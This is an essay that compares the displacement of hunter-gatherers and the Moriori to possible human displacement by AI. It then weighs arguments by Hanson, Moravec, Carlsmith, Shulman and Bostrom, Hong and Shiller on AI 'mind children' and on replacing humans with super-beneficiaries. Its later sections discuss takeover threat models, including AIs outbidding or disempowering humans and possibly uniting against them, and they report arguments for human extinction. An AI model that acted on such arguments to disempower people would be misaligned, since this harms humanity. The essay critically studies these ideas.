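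Smallpox broke out around Sydney in 1789, within 15 months of the British arrival. In a study published in July 2026, Nitschke and colleagues modelled how the disease could have spread along the routes people walked. Assuming that it was fatal in 60% of cases, they estimate that it killed between 40,000 and 220,000 people in south-eastern Australia, according to James Cook University's *Modelling reveals Sydney's 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000*. One of the researchers told Live Science that the likely source was dried smallpox scabs that British medics carried for inoculation, and that the release might have been accidental (*British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak*). David Ingrey, a senior Dharawal elder, says that many families suspect the release was deliberate, and that this still needs investigation.

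As the colony grew, settlers took land for crops and livestock along the eastern and southern edges of the continent, and killed many of the people who lived there. *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put the number killed at tens of thousands at least, and possibly above 100,000. Most of the killing took place in the first half of the 19th century, but it continued into the 1930s. Courts rarely punished the killers. After they convicted some of the men responsible for the Myall Creek massacre of 1838, written accounts of killings increasingly left out the number of dead, so any total is uncertain.

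Williams and colleagues also estimate how many people died earlier than they would have without colonisation. If 2.51 million people lived in Australia in 1788, there were about 2.39 million such deaths by 1861, or some 32,500 a year. The plausible range is 0.75 million to 5 million. They infer these deaths from the fall in population, so they cannot separate deaths from disease, killings by settlers and deaths caused by the breakdown of people's society.

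The share of the decline caused by killing depends on how many people lived in Australia in 1788. If 2.39 million people died early, even 100,000 killings would account for only about 4% of the deaths. But if the population in 1788 was only 300,000, it had fallen by little more than 100,000 by 1861, and tens of thousands of killings would account for much of the decline. Disease and dispossession also made each other worse. Communities that had just lost many people to smallpox found it harder to resist settlers, and people who had lost their hunting grounds and water were less likely to survive the next epidemic.

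Dispossession continued long after the first outbreak. Shane Ingrey of the Gujaga Foundation, a Dharawal organisation, disputes the common belief that smallpox wiped out the Aboriginal people of Sydney. In remarks published by James Cook University, he says his people were fishing in the harbour again within about a month. They lived around it until the 1880s, when the authorities forced the remaining families to move to La Perouse. The community there still passes on its language and culture.

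### Aboriginal numbers since 1788

Estimates of Australia's Aboriginal population in 1788 have risen greatly. Around 1930, the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown proposed 250,000 to 300,000, but he knew this was probably too low, because most of his evidence described communities that colonisation had already reduced. Later scholars who made some allowance for disease suggested 750,000 to 800,000 or more.

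Williams and colleagues combine estimates from archaeological remains, DNA and the amount of plant growth that could have supported people, without using historical observations. Their median estimate is 2.51 million people, with a 75% confidence interval of 1.13 to 4.41 million. These methods are indirect and sometimes very imprecise. One of the genetic studies they use implies a breeding population of between 23,000 and 5.9 million.

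| Year | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Approximate share of Australia's population |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 250,000–300,000 (Radcliffe-Brown) or 2.51 million (Williams and colleagues) | 100% |
| 1861 | 177,000–193,000 | 14% |
| 1930 | 80,000 | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 813,000 | 3.2% |

Settlers probably became the majority around 1847. The Indigenous population kept falling until about 1930 and has since increased tenfold. The 2021 census count is nearly three times Radcliffe-Brown's estimate for 1788 but about a third of the newer estimate, so whether numbers have recovered depends on which estimate is right. The Indigenous share of the population has also risen since 1930 but is still small.

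Even if no Indigenous people had died early, immigration would have made them a minority. The 2021 census counted about 24.6 million other people. If 2.51 million Indigenous people lived alongside them, the Indigenous share would be about 9%. The actual share is 3.2%, and the difference is a rough measure of how much was lost through early deaths and the births those deaths prevented.

Changes in who counts as Indigenous explain part of the recovery. Until 1967 the Australian constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population totals, and the first comprehensive census of Indigenous people was in 1971. The census now relies on how people describe themselves, and more people now identify as Indigenous. The increase from 80,000 in 1930 to 813,000 in 2021 averages about 2.6% a year. The New Daily (2024) reports that official projections for even the fastest-growing parts of the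 country are only 2% to 2.4% a year. Birth rates were higher in the past, but they may not explain the whole increase. The 2021 census also missed some people, and the official estimate that corrects for this is close to a million.

The recovery of Australia's Indigenous population has not brought back the hunter-gatherer way of life. In 2021 about 41% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people lived in major cities, 44% in regional areas and only 15% in remote areas.

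### Māori and Moriori

In New Zealand, Māori hunted and fished but also grew crops such as sweet potato. Moriori, the Indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, were hunter-gatherers. The climate there was too cold for the crops their Polynesian ancestors had grown, so they lived by fishing, gathering, and hunting seals and birds.

In the early 19th century, Māori tribes obtained muskets from Europeans and fought a long series of wars with one another, in which between 20,000 and 40,000 people died. In 1835, members of the Ngāti Tama and Ngāti Mutunga tribes invaded the Chathams. They killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. There had been roughly 2,000 Moriori before the invasion, and by the 1860s, 1,561 had died. The invaders also came from a non-industrial society, but they had guns and experience of war, while Moriori custom forbade killing.

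New Zealand's 2023 census counted 1,806 Moriori, close to their number before the invasion. They are about 0.04% of the country's population, and few of them live on the Chathams.

Māori also suffered greatly from disease, war and the loss of land under colonisation. Their population fell from perhaps 100,000 when James Cook arrived in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896. In 2023, nearly 890,000 people identified as Māori, about 18% of New Zealand's population. Their numbers have recovered, although they lost their majority, and their share of the population is far larger than that of Indigenous Australians. This difference may be partly because Māori had lived at higher densities and had guns early, and because many of their chiefs signed a treaty with Britain in 1840, although colonial governments often broke it.

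### Living standards after the change

Whether people became better off when they stopped hunting and gathering depends on when they did it and whether they had a choice.

The first farmers probably lived worse than the hunter-gatherers before them in several respects. Vejar reports claims that farmers were about six inches shorter, got too little protein and too few vitamins, and had more illness. They also worked longer hours, if hunter-gatherers really worked only 14 hours a week. Figures that low usually cover only time spent finding food, not cooking or making tools.

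Scholars used to assume that hunter-gatherers lived in hunger and disease, a view associated with the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. *History, Diet, and Hunter-Gatherers* explains that fieldwork in Africa in the 1960s challenged this view. *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, a survey of the dispute on the blog Cold Takes, describes a popular belief at the other extreme, that the world before farming was a sort of paradise. It warns that the subject is easy to get confused about.

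Farming produced more food from each piece of land, but for thousands of years the extra food mostly fed more people and did not make the average person richer. Rulers also took much of what farmers produced beyond their own needs. Living standards in industrial countries are now far higher in many ways. Nearly all children there survive to adulthood, which no people without modern medicine has ever achieved. But these gains came some 10,000 years after the first crops, so the people who gave up foraging did not benefit from them.

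Recent hunter-gatherers have often had good reasons to keep foraging. Kramer and Codding introduce a series of case studies in which the benefits of foraging often outweigh those of the available alternatives. The Pumé of Venezuela have had access to bitter manioc as a crop for hundreds of years but have not come to depend on it more. In Nepal, the Raute trade with farmers but resist pressure to settle. Vejar quotes one of the rhymes they use to defend their way of life: "Having no farmland what shall we eat?"

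These cases do not show that everyone who gave up foraging made a mistake. People are more likely to keep foraging where it works well and the alternatives are poor, so those who remain are not a random sample. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because recent hunter-gatherers may have survived mainly on land that farmers did not want (Marlowe 2005, *Hunter-gatherers and human evolution*). Their ancestors, who also had the better land, could have lived more comfortably.

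Many hunter-gatherers had no real choice about how their lives changed. Kramer and Codding describe how governments and missionaries pushed them into permanent settlements, and how states opened their land to companies and tourists. Some groups now have health care, schools and paid work, while others have lost control of their land and received very little.

Australia shows how lasting the harm can be. *Profile of First Nations people*, published by the country's official health statistics agency (AIHW), attributes today's inequities in Indigenous health at least in large part to colonisation and racism. It also lists language, family ties and connection to traditional land as things that can protect health. An Indigenous Australian today can have medical care that nobody had in 1788 and still be in worse health than other Australians.

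### Uncontacted peoples today

Some Indigenous peoples still avoid sustained contact with the rest of the world. In a 2025 report, the Indigenous rights group Survival International counted at least 196 such peoples and groups. Of these, 124 are in Brazil, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). Some also grow crops, so not all are pure hunter-gatherers.

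Survival International warns that half of uncontacted Indigenous groups may be gone within a decade unless states and businesses protect them, according to PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade*. Loggers, miners and oil companies want the groups' land, and governments have little electoral reason to protect people who do not vote.

That forecast is uncertain. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated Indigenous peoples, told Mongabay that he did not have enough information to endorse the ten-year claim, although he agreed that the world had reached a tipping point. Outsiders often do not know how many people belong to a group, so it is hard to say how close the group is to dying out.

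*Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues that well-organised teams can prevent most deaths after contact if they provide medical treatment and food for long enough. The Yora died after their carers left, so a contact team has to be ready to stay for years or even decades. With that care, a people that stays above about 30 to 50 members has reasonable prospects of long-term survival. Walker and colleagues add that it must keep enough land to live on. Survival International emphasises these peoples' right to live as they choose on their own land, and a safe method of contact would not give outsiders the right to impose it.

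The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. The rights in the Declaration apply to Indigenous peoples regardless of their share of the national population. They include the right to self-determination, to live free from genocide and forced assimilation, to keep the land they have traditionally owned or used and their means of subsistence, and to access health services without discrimination. Governments may not relocate Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent, and peoples who have lost land without such consent have a right to redress.

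The Declaration is not legally binding in itself, so its effect depends on national laws and on whether governments enforce them. Nobody can ask uncontacted peoples for permission to log or mine their land without making the contact they avoid, so a government that takes the Declaration's requirement of consent seriously has to keep others out.

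## Arguments by comparison: hunter-gatherers, later generations and children

Barnett compared humans in an age of AI to hunter-gatherers. Grilo compared them to people born before 1960, who control less of the world each year but have little to fear from the young. A third comparison, older than their exchange, treats AIs as humanity's children.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the form of arguments by comparison. If B has some feature C, and A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, then A has C too. In the post's example, governments regulate cigarettes, and AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate AI. The hard part is deciding which similarities are relevant.

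Comparison with a past case can prove that an outcome is possible and show how it came about, but it can't show how likely the outcome is. If four out of seven groups overtaken by stronger or more numerous neighbours fared well, that does not give humans a four in seven chance of faring well, because the groups were not chosen at random. Adding the Neanderthals to the list would lower the figure to one in two, and adding another aristocracy that fared well would raise it again.

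### Hunter-gatherers and industrial societies

Barnett compares biological humans to hunter-gatherers and AIs to industrial societies. The comparison is meant to show that a people who are safe today may later be in danger from a society that outgrows them.

AIs could outgrow humans as farmers outgrew hunter-gatherers, but much faster. At the growth rates assumed for early farming, farmers took about 7,200 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. In the two-rate example, AIs go from holding 1% of all wealth to half in 20 years. Hunter-gatherers in Europe had many generations to move, marry farmers or take up farming, whereas a child born at the start of the AI expansion would be only 20 when AIs became richer than humans. Some of the worst historical episodes, such as the smallpox outbreak around Sydney and the invasion of the Chatham Islands, also happened quickly.

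AIs might also become more powerful than humans, as peoples with guns and large states were more powerful than hunter-gatherers. But humans start from a better position than hunter-gatherers did, because humans own today's armies, courts and data centres. The Moriori, for example, never owned the muskets that their invaders brought.

Farmers got more food from an acre than foragers did, so they had a reason to want the foragers' land even without ill will. Digital minds that needed less energy than a human would have a similar reason to want the energy that humans use.

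But humans could fare worse than hunter-gatherers did, in two respects. First, farmers and foragers were both human, so they needed the same air, water and food. Settlers took Aboriginal people's hunting grounds, but they had no reason to make Australia unfit for human life, since they meant to live there. AIs might need only chips and electricity. Second, the medicines that industrial societies developed for themselves also worked on everyone else, which is why antibiotics could save the Northern Ache. An AI economy would not develop human medicine for its own use.

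Individual hunter-gatherers could also join the larger society. Many did so on bad terms, and some because governments forced them, but their children could grow up as ordinary farmers or city-dwellers. This is partly why hunter-gatherers left so many descendants even though they almost vanished as a share of the population. A human can work with AIs but cannot become a digital mind without uploading, which may never be possible and some people would regard as dying. This difference matters less to Barnett, who counts uploading among people's options.

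Aboriginal hunter-gatherers could not decide what British settlers would value or when they would arrive, but humans choose how to train AIs and could still decide to build them more slowly. This advantage is large if developers can give AIs lasting goals, and smaller if they can't or if AIs come to design most later AIs. Most people also have no say, because a few companies and governments make the decisions.

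The hunter-gatherer comparison gives least support to Barnett's suggestion that the outcome might not be very bad. Farmers and factory workers can be happy or miserable, and the lives of the billions of people alive today matter, whatever wrongs came before. Nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of AIs. If AIs have no experiences, a closer parallel would be an Australia where settlers removed the inhabitants and then left only machines. The comparison assumes that the winners' lives have value, which is the point in dispute.

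The history of hunter-gatherers can be cited both to reassure and to alarm. The world did not end when they became a minority, and there are now far more people than there were before farming, many of them living much better. But settlers and invaders killed, enslaved and dispossessed many of the people they displaced, and those they killed never shared in the later prosperity. The history does not show that these wrongs were necessary for that prosperity. Hunter-gatherers' share of the population fell mostly because other populations grew, which did not require massacres.

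### Foragers, retirees and the law

Hanson compared humans to foragers eight years before Barnett did. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes three eras (foraging, farming and industry) and writes that people who adopted each new way of life quickly displaced and dominated those who kept to the old one. He expects a fourth era to push humans to the margins too, but into a comfortable retirement, which most foragers did not get.

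He explains the difference by suggesting that the weak may be safe if they are protected by the same institutions that the strong use to keep the peace among themselves. British settlers had courts and land titles of this kind, but their law treated Australia as belonging to nobody, so it did not protect Aboriginal people's land. Humans would start inside the AIs' property system, because it would be the one humans already use. The foragers' fate is therefore a clearer warning for people excluded from the law of the strong than for people included in it. This does not settle whether AIs would keep humans in the system, and the treaty that Māori chiefs signed with Britain shows that a formal place in the law may not be enough to protect people.

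Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a hopeful version of the hunter-gatherer comparison in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He noted that foragers in a good climate could get several days' food from an afternoon of fishing or picking berries. He thought this past had prepared people well for a life of leisure, in which a robot economy would supply them as nature once supplied their ancestors. The comparison can support either his view or Barnett's, depending on whether a writer picks the period when hunter-gatherers still had their land, as Moravec does, or the period when they were losing it, as Barnett does.

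### People born after 1960

Grilo's comparison is narrower. He wanted to show that a falling share does not imply a great risk, and one counterexample is enough to show that.

Barnett replied that the young could vote to cut medical spending, which could lead to earlier deaths, or to raise taxes on accumulated wealth, much of which belongs to old people. He thought such things had happened many times. His examples show how a group can lose out under laws that everyone accepts as legitimate, but they do not show that the young are a great risk to the old. Most young people have older relatives, and most expect to need a pension and medical care themselves.

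The reason the older group is shrinking weakens the comparison. People born before 1960 are dying of old age, and nobody new can join them. By about 2080 hardly any will be left, however well the young treat them. A woman who dies at 90 after a full life loses her share of the world in the way she always expected to. This is different from the loss suffered by a woman of 30 who can no longer afford land, food or children because AIs have outbid her, although both would appear in the statistics as a falling share.

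Biological humans as a group can also keep having children, so they could need protection for much longer than the older generation does. Suppose a stronger group has a 0.1% chance each year of taking everything a weaker one owns. Over 40 years, roughly the longest that most of the older generation could still need protection, the risk adds up to about 4%. Over 1,000 years, it is about 63%.

The old also lose their share to people they care about. Parents usually want their children and grandchildren to do well, and may be glad to see them inherit the world. If AIs displaced humans, those children and grandchildren would be displaced too.

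Grilo's other example, people who lived 500 years ago, proves less, because nobody alive today can harm the dead. A comment under *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the related objection that people may have different values from their ancestors but have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

The comparison with later generations is reassuring partly because such distant generations have never met. But in his Quillette essay on AI fears, Hanson notes that a fast-growing AI economy might put living humans through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. They would then have to share the world with successors as remote from them as people today are from the first farmers.

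### Moravec's mind children

The comparison with later generations would be stronger if AIs were humanity's children. Moravec developed this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that machines were doing more every year to store and extend that culture. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human help, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec wrote that the human race would have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not consider this oblivion.

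In 1995 an interviewer for *Wired* suggested to Moravec that robots would bring about humanity's demise. According to Elon University's database of predictions, he replied that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He expected people to choose each step freely, first buying a robot to clean the house, later upgrading to one that learned, and then to one that said it was conscious.

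Moravec's comparison is wrong as a statement about the species, because children keep *Homo sapiens* in existence and robots alone would not. In Torres's terms, a world with only robots would be terminal but not final extinction. Whether the successors deserve to be called children depends on what they are like. Moravec (1999) describes them in *Robot* as machines that will learn our skills and "share our goals and values". Most parents would find it easy to be generous to heirs like that, but people who fear AI doubt that AIs will share human values.

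Moravec also did not plan to treat the machines much like children. In *The Age of Robots* he proposed that humans live on pensions funded by taxes on robot companies, with a retirement age that falls gradually towards birth. Only humans would vote. Robots would remain in "disenfranchised bondage", however intelligent they became, and their makers would design them to enjoy it. The companies' software would include human rights and competition law, and law-abiding companies would suppress any that went wrong.

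In Moravec's scenario, people who wanted to turn themselves into much more powerful machines would have to give up their legal status as humans and leave Earth. Beings in space that failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be "eaten", and Moravec thought this might happen routinely to humans who left Earth too late. The people who stay on Earth are safe because they control the machines and keep the most dangerous ones elsewhere. Few parents treat their children this way, and a parent who had to would have good reason to fear them.

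### Hanson's descendants

Hanson took up the idea in his 2023 Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, crediting Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the phrase "mind children". He thinks people fear AIs as they would fear invading aliens, and that this is a mistake because AIs are "literally our descendants".

He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that for at least 10,000 years, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like love, laughter, art, law and democracy, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. AIs will therefore carry our "genes". Natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so he concludes that hostility to AIs is an evolutionary error.

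Hanson also accuses people of a double standard, in remarks that Grilo quoted to Barnett. He says people expect their biological descendants to become more powerful than they are, hold different values and win any conflicts with them, and don't seem to mind. In his view, they demand guarantees only from AIs. Barnett said he agreed with Hanson.

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) replies that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. AIs may inherit our memes (units of culture that pass from mind to mind), but they do not inherit our DNA. A person carries several lines of inheritance, and these can compete. The post argues that Hanson's definition would count even the bacteria that leave a person's gut as descendants. On its view, people who object to AIs replacing them are defending one lineage against competition from another, which is not an evolutionary mistake.

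This seems right as biology, but neither side can settle what anyone should want by appealing to biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies, yet people who use contraception are not making a moral mistake. At most, Hanson's argument removes one bad reason for hostility, the instinctive fear of strangers. It doesn't show that these descendants would make a good future or treat living humans well.

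Hanson also makes a comparison with forbidding people to leave Earth because space settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. He thinks it would be a mistake to take sides before there were any settlers, because they would be our descendants too. But he makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Anyone who expects to have human grandchildren in a world built for AIs is in that position.

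### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith examined Hanson's case in a 2024 essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, which means treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it seems different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson believes AIs are no worse on either count, which would make the extra fear only favouritism towards our own group.

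Hanson expects AIs to be much like humans because people will design them for human jobs, and because laws and social pressure will constrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough. An AI that does a human's job well doesn't necessarily have a human's values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs have most of the hard power, such as weapons. He adds that some fears of difference are reasonable, such as the fear of someone who likes to murder gaining power.

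Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that future humans will be very different from us. Hanson thinks competition, chance and new technology have changed values greatly, with little help from reasoning, and that values will keep changing even without AI. Caplan disputes this on Econlib. He thinks human nature is largely constant and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction. Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the ancient Greeks would object to modern values if they had time to reflect.

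But suppose Hanson is right that our human descendants will come to care about things we would find worthless even if we understood them fully. Carlsmith replies that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to influence the values of future humans too. That would remove the double standard by making people more worried about humans, not less worried about AIs.

Hanson might argue that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being would be glad that the process that produced it did not aim at different values. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we had not interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left us free to differ. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments would have changed his mind,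 he would have been wrong by his own standards to prevent its abolition. This gives people a reason to allow changes they would come to endorse, but not to accept every change.

The same test applies to the hunter-gatherer comparison. People in industrial societies tend to think the world turned out well, but they are products of the change they are judging.

Carlsmith still thinks Hanson has noticed something important. He is uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks those who work on AI alignment should feel the same unease about AIs. But he distinguishes choosing which mind will exist from altering one that already does. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that will create Bill instead has not brainwashed Sally. Carlsmith admits, however, that current AI training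 does not look like creating a mind from scratch, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

### Speed, shared nature and upbringing

Human children take about 20 years to grow up, so their parents have decades to get used to them before they run the world. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, imagined mind children that think a million times faster than people. At that speed, 20 years of experience would take about ten and a half minutes. Parents can correct a child's character while the child is still weaker than they are, but they would have little chance to do this if several generations could pass in a few hours.

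Human children also have much the same bodies and feelings as their parents, even when their opinions differ. They feel pain and hunger and usually become attached to the people who care for them. So far, this has somewhat limited how alien they can be. AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing and may pick up human values from it. But a system can learn to describe kindness without being kind, so Hanson's list of inherited values needs evidence about how AIs behave when they have power.

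AIs also differ from children in how they are raised. A family raises a few children over many years, and if one turns out badly the damage is usually limited, whereas a company can train one AI and run millions of copies that share any flaw it has. The company might reasonably compare itself to a parent, but most people have no part in training AIs. To them, AIs are more like a powerful neighbour's children, and people don't normally feel obliged to leave their house to a neighbour's children.

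### Gorillas, conquistadors, retirees and aristocrats

Writers on AI often compare humans to gorillas, which are much stronger than people but whose survival now depends largely on what people do. The comparison adds a difference in intelligence so large that gorillas cannot bargain with people, sue them or join them. People can also destroy gorillas' habitat without being hostile to them, because they want timber or farmland. But people also protect gorillas because they value them, even though gorillas have nothing to trade. Humans would begin with far more power over AIs than gorillas ever had over humans.

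The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows that a group can take power while it is still a tiny share of the population. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Smallpox had killed many of its defenders, and most of the army that besieged it came from peoples who resented Aztec rule, such as the Tlaxcalans.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett argued that AIs would not naturally unite against humans, just as clever people do not unite against everyone else. Conflicts over power would probably divide the world along lines other than AI versus human, and any AI that tried to recruit others for a revolt would risk exposure. In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, local peoples did fight on both sides. Yet the Tlaxcalans, who had helped the Spanish win, also came under Spanish rule. Mixed alliances make a united revolt less likely, but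 they don't guarantee that the weaker group will keep its independence.

Retirees are a more hopeful case, and Assadi's argument about Alaska explains their safety without relying on affection. Moravec thought retirement communities were too sleepy a model for a whole species. He preferred the Gulf monarchies, where oil pays for foreign workers and citizens get free health care, free schooling and easy government jobs. Foreigners outnumber citizens in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which shows that a minority can live well and keep political control for decades. But those citizens control the police and can deport the workers, and humans might not have that power over AIs.

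Like Duvenaud, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) treats the decline of the landed aristocracy as a warning. One commenter on it drew nearly the opposite lesson. The aristocrats could in theory have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to protect their position. The commenter thinks a peaceful loss of human power need not be bad, and is much less troubling if AIs deserve control over the future as human children do. But the industrial workers and merchants who gained from the aristocrats' decline were people, whose interests clearly counted. Applying the same reasoning to AIs requires first showing that their interests count too, and how much.

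## Moral theories that count only welfare

Welfarism is the view that only welfare, meaning how well or badly each individual's life goes, makes an outcome better or worse. It offers the simplest way to weigh the interests of AIs against those of humans. Most welfarists care about the survival of *Homo sapiens*, or the human share of anything, only if it makes somebody's life better or worse. But they still have to compare worlds that contain different individuals, or different numbers of them. Philosophers call a theory that ranks such worlds a population axiology.

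### Four ways to count welfare

Suppose a world contains n individuals, and wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of individual i. This value is positive if the life is worth living and negative if it is bad on balance.

- On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare: V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- On the average view, it is welfare per individual: V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n.
- On the prioritarian view, a gain counts for more if it goes to someone badly off: V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a curve that keeps rising but flattens out, such as the square root.
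- On a strong person-affecting view, world B is better than world A only if it is better for somebody: wᵢ(B) > wᵢ(A) for at least one individual i who exists in both. Likewise, B is worse only if it is worse for somebody.

None of these views treats a falling human share as bad in itself. Suppose a world of 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 1, gains 990 billion digital minds and nothing changes for the humans. On the total and prioritarian views, the world improves as long as the digital minds have lives worth living. On the average view, it improves only if they are better off than the humans. If each digital mind has a welfare of 0.5, the average falls from 1 to about 0.5. On a strong person-affecting view, the new world is neither better nor worse, because nobody who exists in both worlds has gained or lost.

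This example assumes that the digital minds take nothing from the humans. The same views become much more threatening to the humans when both groups need the same resources.

### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Maximizing total welfare would require sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick considered an embarrassment for utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be such beings. They use the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

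Copying, low running costs and fast thinking would all make digital minds efficient in this sense. Other ways to make them efficient depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers might design minds that feel more of it than evolved animals do. Evolution selected more strongly for intense pain than for intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal matters nearly as much. If well-being means getting what one wants, a digital mind could have a desire that is trivially satisfied, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind could have more of each.

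The fourteen-stars example is at least as good a reason to doubt that theory of well-being as to build such a mind, and some philosophers do not count the satisfaction of unreasonable desires toward well-being. But Shulman and Bostrom's argument does not depend on odd desires, because a digital mind could want love, knowledge and company, as humans do, and get them in virtual reality using few resources.

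Their split, which gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans, is a bargain between people with different moral views. Suppose super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and an ordinary human sees no value in a world without people. The three policies would then compare roughly as follows.

| Policy | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to an ordinary human |
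|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0.1% of the maximum | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 90% or more |

Either side would value a coin toss between the first two policies at about half the maximum, so both should prefer the bargain. The total utilitarian should refuse it only if more than 99.99% sure of getting everything, and the human only if about 90% sure or more. Shulman and Bostrom add that the bargain would hedge against moral error and avoid conflict.

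AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay on the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, objects that this plan would give AIs the cosmos and humans a terrarium, and argues that utilitarians who could not have both would almost certainly choose the AIs. This is true of a strict total utilitarian, who would regret even the 0.01%, since the same resources could produce 1,000 times as much welfare elsewhere. The essay also points out that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. In practice, the choice might be between a policy that makes human survival safer and one that makes a vast population of happy AIs more likely. The percentages in the bargain do not show how much risk of human extinction to accept.

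### Replacing humans one at a time

*Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) shows how hard it is for a welfarist to defend any human share. Hong calls super-beneficiaries "supers" and assumes that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten supers, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Beneficent Replacement is the principle that replacing any happy human with ten such supers makes the world better, no matter who else exists.

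Suppose one human in a world of 100 is replaced by 10 supers. The world now has 99 humans and 10 supers, and by the principle it is better than before. The principle applies to the last human exactly as it did to the first, so there is no natural place to stop. After 100 replacements, the world has 1,000 supers and no humans. If "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), this last world is better than all the others.

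Most welfarist theories imply this principle. Assuming nobody else exists, the table gives the value of one human with a welfare of 1 and of the ten supers who could exist instead.

| View | One human | Ten supers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | 1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian, ignoring welfare above the human level | 1 | 10 |
| Critical-level, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 |

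The critical-level view values a life by how far its welfare exceeds some threshold, so a life below the threshold makes the world worse. A threshold far above the supers' welfare would block replacement, but human lives would then count as bad too, and the view would favour extinction.

The average view is the least favorable to humans. A total utilitarian would welcome happy humans if they used no resources that supers could use. But in a world where everyone else has a welfare of 100, a human with a welfare of 1 lowers the average even if she uses no resources.

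Of the standard views, only strong person-affecting ones avoid Beneficent Replacement. The ten supers do not exist in the world with the human, so Hong assumes that they are neither better nor worse off for existing. Nobody gains from the swap, then, and the human does not lose from it, because in the supers' world the human never exists. Hong concludes that, on a strong person-affecting view, the two worlds must be incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good and one of the supers, "Super Siri", then became 100 times happier, the improvement for her would make the new world better than the human one, even though nobody who exists in both worlds would be better off.

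The view therefore gives no reason to replace humans with supers or to create new generations of humans. On this view, killing people to make room for supers can be wrong, because the victims would exist either way and lose years of life. But the view gives no grounds for objecting if people freely have fewer children until no humans are left and nobody suffers.

A strong person-affecting view also has trouble with ordinary decisions about the future. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, people can conserve natural resources or exploit them. In Hong's version, conserving gives both the present generation and the next a welfare of 100. Exploiting gives the present generation 110 and the next only 50, but the choice also changes which people are born. No individual is worse off under exploitation, so on this view it cannot be worse, though most people think it is. A weaker version treats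 benefits to particular people as one important consideration among several, so it can favour conservation, but it can also favour replacement.

Even a strong person-affecting view protects humans only until supers exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that supers would then be among the individuals who can gain or lose, and a simple utilitarian would give them everything. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued, along these lines, that people have reason not to create such beings. This position is coherent, but it depends on everyone refusing, since a single company that created supers would also create their claims.

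### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) accepts the conclusion that Hong wants to avoid. It argues that once people can design artificial beings with significantly better lives than humans, and can support them more efficiently, people should engineer human extinction to free resources for those beings.

He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and the decline that comes with age.

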